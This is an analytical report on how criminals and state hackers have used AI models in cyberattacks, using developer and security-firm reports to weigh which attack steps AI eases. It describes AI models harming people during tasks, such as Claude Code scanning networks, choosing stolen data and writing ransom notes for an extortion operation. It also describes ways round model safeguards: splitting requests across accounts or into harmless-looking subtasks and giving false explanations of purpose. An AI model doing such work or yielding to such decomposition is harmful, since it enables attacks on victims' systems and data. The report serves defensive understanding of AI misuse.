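# What Attackers' Observed Use of AI Models Reveals about Bottlenecks in Cyberattacks

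## What a bottleneck in a cyberattack is

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, misuse or disable other people's computers and accounts, usually for money, for intelligence or to do damage. Large attacks usually involve several steps. The attacker picks a victim, studies it, finds a way in, works through the network, takes or destroys something, and then turns the result into cash or useful information. Every step takes labour, and some take skills that few people have.

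Since 2024, AI developers, security firms and governments have published reports on how criminals and state hackers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The reports describe which parts of an attack people gave to a model and which they did themselves. This division of work doesn't reliably show which parts had been holding attackers back, because attackers may delegate a task that never slowed them down much and keep doing one that did.

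In this report, a threat actor is a person or group that prepares or carries out cyberattacks. The operator is the human running the attack, and an attack step is one stage of it.

### One intrusion from start to finish

Most of the reports classify attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its top-level categories are tactics, each the goal of one stage of an attack, such as getting in or copying data out. Each tactic contains techniques, the concrete ways of reaching that goal. Analysts have mostly used a version with 14 tactics for company networks. In the April edition of its *Updates* (2026), MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and by October it counted 15. A report with 14 tactics and a report with 15 therefore cover much the same behaviour.

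Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. It is a good example because outsiders have read one gang's internal messages. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the chats of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 168,000 of the messages.

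Choosing a target takes little time but a good deal of judgement: who can pay, and who will bring the police down on the gang. Conti had a rule against attacking healthcare. In one exchange a member defended the choice of a sports treatment centre on the ground that it had no resuscitation unit. (The group attacked Ireland's health service all the same.)

Reconnaissance means learning which systems the victim exposes to the internet, who works there and what the organisation is worth. Much of it is slow rather than difficult. One Conti manager budgeted $9,000 a month for four people doing open-source intelligence (research in public material).

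Attackers next need tools, which MITRE files under Resource Development: malware, servers to control it, and tests to make sure that antivirus products miss it. Building these from scratch takes programmers and reverse engineers, who take finished software apart to learn how it works. The same manager's reverse-engineering team of 16 cost $23,347 a month. Renting is far cheaper. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), a study of the trade in infected computers, put the rent of password-stealing malware at $125 to $200 a month.

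Attackers can gain first access by exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee, using a stolen password, or buying access from someone who is already inside. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches, traced 32% of the intrusions in its 2025 casework to exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives 11% for voice phishing and 10% for an earlier compromise by somebody else, and SecurityWeek's coverage of the same study gives 9% for stolen credentials. Developing a new exploit takes expert research, while access to a computer that somebody else had already infected sold for a median of $5 in the 2023 study, though that was the price of an ordinary infected machine, not one inside a company the buyer had chosen. The median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to the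 22 seconds Kutscher reports for 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection.

Once the operator is inside the network, the work requires skill and becomes hard to plan. The operator has to keep access after a reboot, obtain administrator rights, avoid security software, find out what the network holds, and move from one compromised machine or account to others (lateral movement). This work spans eight of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK. In Mandiant's cases, intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone noticed, and 122 days in espionage cases. These figures don't measure days of work, because an intruder may be idle for much of that time.

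Then the operator gathers the valuable data and copies it out, which MITRE calls Collection and Exfiltration. The main difficulty is the volume of data, because someone has to work out which files matter, and they may be in a foreign language. In a ransomware case, the attacker then encrypts the systems and often destroys the backups (Impact), negotiates, collects cryptocurrency and launders it. A spy does none of this, since disrupting the systems would expose the intrusion and end the access. Espionage ends with an analyst reading the stolen data and somebody acting on it. ATT&CK has no tactic for laundering money or reading stolen documents, so a count by tactics omits both.

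Wages are the largest expense. The Conti manager's budget came to $146,294 a month for about 80 people, and at least $21.9 million of the $31.2 million in expenses that Gray and colleagues traced went on salaries. In the ransomware business, the people who break in and work through the victim's network are typically affiliates, who work on commission and earn more than the salaried staff. In 17 ransom payments to Conti, the money visibly split between two wallets, most often with 20% going to the core group and 80% to the affiliate.

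### Bottleneck, uplift and delegation

A bottleneck is a step whose cost, skill requirements or duration limits how many attacks succeed or how severe they are, so making it easier leads to more successful attacks or more severe ones. A step can take a lot of work or money without being a bottleneck if making it easier would not change the number or severity of successful attacks.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) made this case with online banking. Thieves had plenty of bank passwords. Researchers found 8,310 in ten days of watching a single botnet, a network of infected computers. But the thieves lacked a way to get the money out, since American banks can reverse a transfer that needs only a password. So they recruited money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it by a method that no bank can reverse.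 In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends on $8,100. The bank then takes back the $9,000, and the mule loses $8,100. A Cisco report of the time put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity as high as 10,000 to 1. Under those conditions, a program that stole passwords ten times faster would have added almost nothing to the thieves' income.

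Prices also suggested that mules were in short supply. Sellers offered credentials for at most about 5% of the account balance, leaving roughly 95% or more to whoever could empty the account. This evidence covers only American consumer accounts, and the prices are asking prices, not recorded sales. Ransomware gangs got around the shortage of mules by making victims pay in cryptocurrency, which banks can't call back. It therefore mattered much less to them, although mules were no easier to recruit.

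*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, counts any phase that needs at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources as a bottleneck. This threshold identifies resource-intensive phases, which are not necessarily the ones that limit the attack.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that develops Claude, looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out the comparison more formally. They estimate a baseline with little or no use of AI and then ask how AI changes each of four factors, which, roughly speaking, multiply:

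expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

AI gives attackers volume uplift when it lets them carry out more attacks, efficacy uplift when it helps a larger share of their attacks succeed, and target uplift when it lets them go after bigger or better-defended victims.

A step can be a bottleneck because it often fails, even if it takes little time, since an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five steps each succeed 90% of the time and a sixth succeeds 10% of the time, all independently. The whole attack then succeeds about 6% of the time. Doubling the sixth step's success rate to 20% would raise that to about 12%, while making the other five steps certain to succeed would raise it only to 10%.

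The attacker "without AI" in these comparisons still has search engines, forums and ready-made scripts, so the comparisons measure only what AI adds to those. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, found that AI mostly replaced pasted code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely among people who already had the skill. There was plenty of AI use, but it gave little uplift.

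Delegation means handing an attack step to AI, and it has four levels. At the advice level, the model answers questions and the operator does everything else. At the tool-building level, the model writes the malware or phishing page, and a person uses it. At the execution level, the model runs commands itself, for instance on a machine in the victim's network. At the orchestration level, the model carries out several steps in sequence and uses the result of each to decide what to try next. The model does more at higher levels but doesn't necessarily help the attacker more. Good advice on a problem that had stopped an attacker for months may help more than automatic execution of a step that an ordinary script could do.

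### What a faster step is worth

Suppose that AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the untouched part plus *p*/*s* for the accelerated part. The overall speed-up is therefore:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program, but it also applies to burglary. The table uses invented hours to illustrate an attack that takes 100 operator-hours.

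| Attack step | Hours without AI | Tools ten times faster | All but the last step ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Building tools | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Work in the network | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Sorting data | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Choosing targets and monetising | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 14.5 |
| Speed-up | 1x | 1.37x | 6.9x |

If the model speeds up only tool-building, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37x. Building the tools instantly would raise that only to 1.43x, because the other 70 hours would remain. If everything except the last step goes ten times faster, *p* is 0.95 and the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.095), or 6.9x. The last step, choosing targets and monetising, then takes about a third of the total time, up from a twentieth, and limits the speed-up to 20x however good the model gets.

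The formula counts only hours of work. It leaves out attacks that were impossible at any speed because nobody on the team could do one of the steps. It also leaves out waiting, such as the days before an employee clicks a link or a victim's lawyers reply, and the work that AI creates. If the operator has to check every finding by hand, the time spent checking should be added to the slow part. Saving hours leads to more attacks only if there are more victims worth attacking and someone to handle the proceeds. Hughes and colleagues argue that for many cybercrime businesses a key barrier to growth is the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers.

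### Why frequent delegation does not prove a bottleneck

When many attackers delegate a step to a model, that shows they find it convenient there, perhaps only because the step is tedious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 69% had used AI to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Working malware could already be rented for under $200 a month, so some of these people may have saved only a week of tedious work or the price of a subscription, while others may have built something they could never have bought. The percentage doesn't show how many were in each group.

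A step that stays with people is just as ambiguous. In the same set of accounts only 54, or 6.5%, used the model for lateral movement. One could conclude that moving through a network is still the hard human part of the job, and perhaps it is. But the number fits several explanations:

- The model fails at the step or refuses it. The step may then still be a bottleneck, and a more capable or less guarded model would ease it.
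- The step was never costly. Ordinary tools did it well enough, so nobody needed a model for it.
- Few actors reach it. Someone who never gets into a network has no lateral movement to delegate, and the fair denominator would be the accounts that got inside, not all 832.
- Nobody sees it. The operator did the step by hand, or with another company's model, or with one running on the attacker's own hardware, and the developer's records hold no trace.

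Different evidence would distinguish these explanations. Logs full of refusals and failed attempts would suggest that the model was unwilling or too weak. Prices and working times from before AI would show whether the step had ever been expensive or slow. Records from the victim's network might reveal lateral movement that the developer never saw. The direct test of a bottleneck is whether comparable attackers hit more victims, or better-defended ones, once AI does the step for them. Published case reports seldom allow that comparison.

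### The candidate bottlenecks

Six candidates come up in the evidence:

- Operator labour: the hours of people skilled enough to work inside a live network. Anthropic names the supply of such operators and the supply of exploits as the "two key constraints" on past operations.
- Exploits: working code for a zero-day (a flaw with no fix at the time of the attack) or an n-day (a flaw already disclosed or fixed but still open on unpatched systems).
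- Credentials and first access: passwords, login tokens and footholds, stolen or bought.
- Orchestration: keeping many steps and victims going at once. A model needs a harness for this, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
- Access to capable models: accounts that the developer has not yet closed, or LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials or cloud accounts to run models at the victim's expense.
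- Human decisions on targets and money: whom to attack, what to demand and how to get paid.

Bottlenecks may differ between attackers. An intelligence service with its own exploit writers may have too few people to read what it steals. A teenager with rented malware may have plenty of targets but lack almost everything else.

### What each kind of source sees

An AI developer sees prompts and, where the model acts through tools, the commands it issues and the output that comes back. The developer is therefore well placed to distinguish advice from orchestration, but often cannot tell what happened elsewhere, including whether anyone used the malware a model helped write. The usual records of attack techniques can also miss orchestration. Guru and colleagues point out that the version of ATT&CK they used had no identifier for an AI system that chains steps together on its own.

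Incident responders, such as Mandiant's investigators, see the files, logins and timestamps on the victim's network. They can tell which steps succeeded, but they have more trouble telling who or what carried them out, since a command from a model can look exactly like one a person typed. They also see only the attacks that somebody noticed and asked them to investigate.

Attackers occasionally leave their own servers open to the internet. Researchers who find one can directly examine the attacker's tools, target lists and sometimes instructions to the model, but they learn about only one careless attacker at a time. Governments can combine intelligence, police evidence, victims' reports and information from companies, but their assessments usually give readers the conclusions with little of the underlying evidence.

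## Reports of AI as an assistant, 2024 to early 2026

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that they had shut out five hacking groups linked to governments. OpenAI then began publishing regular updates, and Google published similar reports on the misuse of its Gemini models. In most of the hacking cases in these reports, up to early 2026, somebody asked a chatbot for information, code or text, and then carried out the attack without it. OpenAI and Google both concluded that attackers were getting faster at things they could already do. That doesn't settle whether AI eased a bottleneck, because time can be a bottleneck too.

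### The five groups of February 2024

The leads came from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how its analysts worked from infrastructure that they already associated with known groups, and shared what they found with OpenAI. The company was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them state groups, and presented the five as a sample. Microsoft and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) list what each group wanted:

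- Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit also known as Fancy Bear, asked about satellite communication and radar imaging, and for help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks and experts to target, asked about publicly known software flaws, and drafted text that it probably meant for phishing emails.
- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails. One posed as an international development agency and another tried to lure prominent feminists to a website. The group also asked how to avoid detection on a machine it had already compromised.
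- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, researched companies and security tools, wrote scripts, translated messages, and asked about commands of the kind an intruder uses after breaking in.
- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, used the model much like a search engine, on subjects from intelligence agencies to notable individuals. It also asked for code with apparently malicious intent, and the model declined.

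Microsoft sorted these requests into nine new categories, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", and OpenAI based its later tables on them. The categories describe the subject of a request but not how much of the work the model did. For example, OpenAI later put both a question about how to use a common hacking tool and a set of scripts for AI-driven security testing under "LLM-assisted vulnerability research", although the question was a request for advice and the scripts were a step towards orchestration.

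### Research on targets

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) describes two groups that used ChatGPT largely to look things up. One of them, SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, asked about flaws in particular programs, how people build internet-wide scanners, how to exploit a car manufacturer's infrastructure, and what topics would interest government employees. Meanwhile, it was emailing malware to OpenAI's staff while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem, but security filters blocked the emails.

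The other group, CyberAv3ngers, has suspected ties to the Revolutionary Guards and attacks the controllers that run water and energy systems. It had recently attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania and, in a separate attack, disrupted the water supply in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. It asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices and the names of the routers most used in Jordan. OpenAI noted that attackers would once have found this kind of information with a search engine. The group had often relied on default or weak passwords in earlier campaigns, so it probably already had enough of them.

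The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a broader case, involving several actors whose accounts shared infrastructure with Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two groups that public reporting attributes to China. The actors looked for public information on US Special Operations Command, satellite ground stations and government identity cards. They also asked ChatGPT to improve scripts that scan servers, help write another that tries many passwords, summarise vulnerability reports and suggest ways of exploiting the flaws. OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case, but it found no evidence that the answers gave them anything they couldn't have got from several public sources. There is also no sign that ChatGPT itself ran a scan or accessed a victim's system.

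One of these actors was researching how a model could read the results of a network scan, propose the next commands, and then use their output to propose more. This is the loop a harness runs, and it would have put the model at the orchestration level. OpenAI recorded scripts for this purpose but didn't report that anyone had used them in an attack.

Google looked at many more groups. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) came out in January, and TechTarget reported that the research behind it covered 2024. More than 40 state groups from at least 20 countries had used Gemini, in every phase of an attack, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. Iranian groups used it most, followed by Chinese and North Korean ones, while Russian groups used it little, as a summary in Google's *Exploring the real-world misuse of generative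 AI by threat actors* puts it. (Russian groups may of course have preferred somebody else's model.)

A year later, Google could sometimes link requests to Gemini with real campaigns, as it reports in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025. UNC6418, an unidentified group, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, compiled details on people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in its own campaign, though Google saw no attack that followed directly from the research. Google argues that models can replace much of the manual labour of profiling victims. The UNC6418 case shows that the group used what it had looked up, but not how long the same search would have taken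 by hand or whether the phishing worked.

### Writing and repairing malware

ScopeCreep, another case from June 2025, shows most clearly how an operator and a chatbot divided the work. A Russian-speaking operator had published a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a popular aiming aid for video games. Anyone who ran it received malware that downloaded more malicious files, raised its privileges, tried to hide from antivirus software, stole passwords and login tokens from the browser, and alerted the operator through Telegram.

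The operator asked ChatGPT to debug a network request, help change the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus, connect the malware to Telegram, and get the control server ready for regular use. When the program crashed, they pasted in the error message and the code. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT helped with these tasks and mentions no refusals. But the operator already knew how Windows works internally, and spread the job over many accounts, using each for one small improvement. No single conversation contained the whole project, so the operator presumably kept track of the overall design. They also chose the disguise and put the program online.

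OpenAI's monitoring still detected the accounts, and the company hosting the code removed it. OpenAI judged that the malware's abilities were "not particularly novel" and saw no sign of wide distribution.

The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who sought a model's help with a remote-access program and tools for stealing passwords. The model refused direct requests for exploits and for keyloggers, which record what a victim types. It supplied smaller pieces of code that also have lawful uses, and OpenAI thinks the developer then put them together. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. The refusals therefore left the assembly to someone who could already do it. A beginner might not have known which pieces to ask for.

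In the remaining malware cases, the operators mostly wanted existing code fixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) describes how STORM-0817, an Iranian group, asked for help with unfinished malware and with a tool that collects Instagram profiles. The Washington Times (2024) quotes OpenAI's finding that the group appeared to be testing the tool on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government. UNC795, a Chinese group in Google's 2026 tracker, used Gemini several days a week to troubleshoot code and do research. The group also used it to create an AI tool for auditing code, though Gemini refused to build capabilities that broke Google's rules. APT41, another Chinese group, gave Gemini the documentation of open-source tools and asked what they could be used for.

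Asking a model for help can also expose the attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes accounts with possible links to North Korea that wanted help with a tool for guessing remote-desktop passwords and with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors. According to OpenAI, they got either refusals or nothing new. But while debugging, the operators revealed the web addresses where they kept malicious files then unknown to security vendors. OpenAI passed the addresses on, and antivirus products now detect the files.

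### Phishing emails and fake employees

Language was the other main use. A Chinese-speaking cluster that OpenAI closed in October 2025 targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It had ChatGPT write short, polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers in Chinese, English and Japanese, and adjust their tone or regional vocabulary. The same people asked for help with malware and looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to find targets and write to them automatically. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they did. Even with ChatGPT's help, they made mistakes. Their emails contained implausible contact details, and they protected their malware's traffic with a simple key that never changed, despite having discussed encryption at some length.

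A Korean-language cluster in the same report drafted cryptocurrency-themed phishing and worked on code for extracting saved browser passwords. Its activity overlapped with an espionage campaign that the security firm Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign. According to Google's tracker, the Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. North Korea's UNC2970, which poses as a recruiter, used Gemini to research job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies.

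Some people used AI to get hired by the victim. OpenAI's reports of February and June 2025 describe schemes that resemble North Korea's placement of IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, although OpenAI couldn't establish where the users were from. The users generated CVs, references and answers to live interview questions. Those who apparently got the job had ChatGPT write their code, message their colleagues and invent reasons for avoiding video calls. By June, the users had partly automated writing the CVs, but they still had to recruit people to receive the company laptops. OpenAI couldn't say how often any of this worked.

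The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, influence campaigns and attempts to approach American officials. None involves a network break-in. In one romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and talked to victims directly. Staff using ChatGPT later took over to press for payment. The scammers' messages suggest that they targeted hundreds of people at once and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures.

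### How much the attackers delegated

The table classifies the main hacking cases by the four levels of delegation. Neither company used these levels, so the classification is an interpretation of what they described. Drafting a phishing email counts as tool-building.

| Actor | Reported by | Steps handed to the model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | OpenAI and Microsoft, Feb 2024 | Technical research, basic scripts | Advice, some tool-building |
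| Emerald Sleet | OpenAI and Microsoft, Feb 2024 | Finding targets, phishing text | Advice, tool-building |
| Crimson Sandstorm | OpenAI and Microsoft, Feb 2024 | Phishing emails, code, avoiding detection | Advice, tool-building |
| Charcoal Typhoon | OpenAI and Microsoft, Feb 2024 | Research, scripts, work inside a network | Advice, tool-building |
| Salmon Typhoon | OpenAI and Microsoft, Feb 2024 | Research, translation, fixing code | Advice |
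| SweetSpecter | OpenAI, Oct 2024 | Research on flaws, debugging, lures | Advice, some tool-building |
| CyberAv3ngers | OpenAI, Oct 2024 | Default passwords, scanning scripts | Advice, some tool-building |
| STORM-0817 | OpenAI, Oct 2024 | Malware repair, collecting profiles | Tool-building |
| North Korea-linked accounts | OpenAI, Feb 2025 | Password-guessing tool, phishing | Advice, tool-building |
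| ScopeCreep | OpenAI, June 2025 | Malware and its control server | Tool-building |
| Keyhole and Vixen Panda | OpenAI, June 2025 | Research, scanning scripts | Advice, tool-building; orchestration planned |
| Russian-speaking developer | OpenAI, Oct 2025 | Malware components | Tool-building |
| Korean-language cluster | OpenAI, Oct 2025 | Phishing, password-stealing code | Tool-building |
| Chinese-speaking cluster | OpenAI, Oct 2025 | Phishing, malware code | Tool-building; automated phishing explored |
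| UNC6418 | Google, Feb 2026 | Finding accounts to attack | Advice |
| APT42 | Google, Feb 2026 | Personas, translation, malware code | Advice, tool-building |
| UNC795 | Google, Feb 2026 | Research, code repair, code-auditing tool | Advice, tool-building |

Neither company reported a model carrying out steps inside a victim's network in any of these cases. This is partly because people were using the models through chat windows, which return text and leave the user to do the rest elsewhere. In October 2024 OpenAI observed that attackers mostly used its models in an intermediate phase, after they had obtained email addresses and other basics and before they released a finished product, which is when a chat assistant is useful. Other attackers were already running intrusions through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2025, so the pattern in the table doesn't hold for every developer's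 product. Even so, VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports Microsoft's view, from its March 2026 update, that most malicious use still consisted of generating text, code or media, and that people made the key decisions.

### Speed without new capability

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al., 2025) reported in October 2025 that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive capability from OpenAI's models. By then OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking. In January 2025, Google described the benefit to attackers as "productivity gains". Later that year, it dropped the claim that the gains were only in productivity, because it had found malware that queries a model while running (Google, 2025). In February 2026, it had still seen no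 "breakthrough capabilities" among state groups.

In 2024, OpenAI said that the five groups' behaviour was consistent with earlier trials, in which outside security experts had found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools without AI. OpenAI's investigators also compared the logged answers with what was publicly available, and repeatedly found nothing that the attackers couldn't have obtained elsewhere.

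These reports are good evidence that the attackers found no new class of attack in these conversations, since the investigators were well placed to notice one. Most of the tasks were ordinary, such as looking up a default password, translating text, or explaining a crash that a programming forum could also have explained. The known outcomes fit as well, since filters stopped SweetSpecter's emails and ScopeCreep apparently reached few people.

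But a model can save attackers time even when the information it provides is available elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group runs 12 phishing campaigns a year and spends half its working time on drafting and debugging. If a model halves the time for that part, the group works 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33, times as fast and can run 16 campaigns a year. As long as success rates and damage per success stay the same, the expected damage also rises by a third. This increase is called volume uplift, and an investigator who looked only for new techniques would miss it. OpenAI's finding about novelty is compatible with a lot of volume uplift or almost none.

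The companies published little that would help decide between the two. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that AI had cut some of its own investigators' analysis from days to minutes, but its accounts of SweetSpecter, ScopeCreep and the two Pandas contain no such figure for the attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so one company's logs may show only part of the time saved.

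AI might also make each attempt more likely to succeed. OpenAI thought the Chinese-speaking cluster sought an advantage in fluency, local detail and persistence. Google argues that models make phishing more effective by removing the clumsy grammar that people recognise it by, but gives no success rates. However, in the scams and influence campaigns of February 2026, OpenAI found that AI-written content didn't seem to determine which posts drew an audience. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the account mattered more than the use of AI.

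The fake employees are probably the hardest case for the developers' judgement. Many people can already answer interview questions in good English, but doing so may be a new capability for a particular applicant. What is publicly available is more useful to a skilled Windows programmer than to someone who can't write the code or hold the conversation. AI may save the programmer an afternoon, but it could decide whether the scheme works at all for an applicant who would otherwise fail. OpenAI had no way of knowing how many applicants were in that position.

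Well-staffed groups may need the help least. In another case from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and its own AI models.

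## The first reports of AI carrying out intrusions, 2025

The operators in OpenAI's and Google's cases used a chatbot's answers but broke into systems themselves. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic published two reports on people who let the model do much of the intrusion work. Both operations used Claude Code, which works in a terminal, where programmers type commands. It can run a command, read the result and choose the next one.

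### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) opens with a data-extortion operation by GTG-2002, Anthropic's label for a criminal who misused Claude. In about a month, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator stole data and threatened to publish it, but didn't encrypt the victims' files.

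The operator gave Claude Code standing instructions that included preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a false explanation of the work's purpose. The model then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, which employees use to log in from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. Inside a network, it looked for the most important servers, extracted credentials, and helped the operator gain higher privileges and reach more machines. When its first attempts to hide a tool from Windows' antivirus failed, it came up with others. Anthropic sometimes describes Claude as carrying out this work and sometimes as advising the operator, so Claude probably did both.

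The operator also had Claude make decisions that people had made in the earlier cases. Claude went through files from a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution, and selected the data to take, including social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents under American arms-export controls. It used the stolen financial data to work out how much ransom to demand. Demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few apparently went higher. Claude also wrote the ransom notes, which included the victim's financial figures and staff numbers, threats tailored to its industry's regulations, and a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It drew up "profit plans" with alternatives such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the people whose records had been stolen.

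This case matters because human decisions about money are one of the candidate bottlenecks. Some of what Claude did resembles the work of Conti's paid researchers. But reading a victim's accounts faster raises a criminal's income only if victims pay, and Anthropic doesn't report any payments. Anthropic calls the ransom amounts "optimal", but it could hardly know that without seeing what the victims were willing to pay. The notes and plans in the report are simulated examples, so outsiders can't judge the originals.

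It is also uncertain how much labour the operator saved. Anthropic concludes that one person can now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Seventeen organisations in a month looks like a lot for one person, but there is no figure for how many the same person could have attacked without AI. The intrusions also began with VPN access that was already compromised, as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) later explained, so first access may never have been this operator's main problem.

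### People who seemed to lack the skill

The August report has better evidence on skill as a bottleneck. GTG-5004, a UK-based seller, had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. A basic version cost $400, a full kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. Unlike ScopeCreep's operator, who already had the skill, the seller couldn't write the encryption, build the evasion features or fix faults without Claude, in Anthropic's judgment.

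Lack of skill was probably this seller's bottleneck, and the model eased it. The case shows much less about ransomware as a whole, because Anthropic identifies no buyers or victims and criminals could already rent malware. Another seller increases the number of attacks only if the product is cheaper or better than existing ones, or reaches customers nobody else would serve.

Anthropic uses the word "bottleneck" in describing North Korea's placement of IT workers in foreign companies. The regime used to train these workers for years at its universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic found operators who apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet held engineering jobs. About 80% of their use of the model was consistent with active employment. OpenAI's cases of fake applicants left open whether such people depended on AI,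 and at least some of the operators Anthropic found seem to have done so. However, Anthropic inferred their abilities from what they typed, and it has no count of the extra workers the regime placed as a result.

Another North Korean group evidently didn't need Claude for its campaign, though it may have used another company's model. The group opened four Claude accounts in October 2024. Automated checks closed two immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Its campaign, which infects software developers through fake job interviews, still compromised more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites.

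### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The second operation came to light in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four, some of which led to the theft of sensitive information. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them.

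The August report describes an earlier nine-month campaign by a Chinese attacker against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. The attacker used Claude for 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, but mainly for advice, analysis and writing code. GTG-1002 instead built a harness around Claude Code so that the model could attack several targets at once with little supervision.

The harness split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude's tools were mostly open-source programs for security testing, and it used them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. The harness also tracked each attack's progress, moved it from phase to phase and collected the results. This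 was delegation at the orchestration level, but the harness, which was ordinary software designed by people, did some of the orchestrating.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost none | Picked the organisations, entered them into the harness and misled the model about the purpose |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems and services and looked for weak points | Reviewed the findings before any attack |
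| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Identified flaws, wrote and tested exploits, reported the results | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Extracted credentials, tested where they worked, mapped the network | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data, sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take out and keep |
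| 6. Documentation | Recorded systems, credentials, stolen data and progress | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

During reconnaissance, Claude kept a separate record for each target. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems. Work could stop and resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct the progress made.

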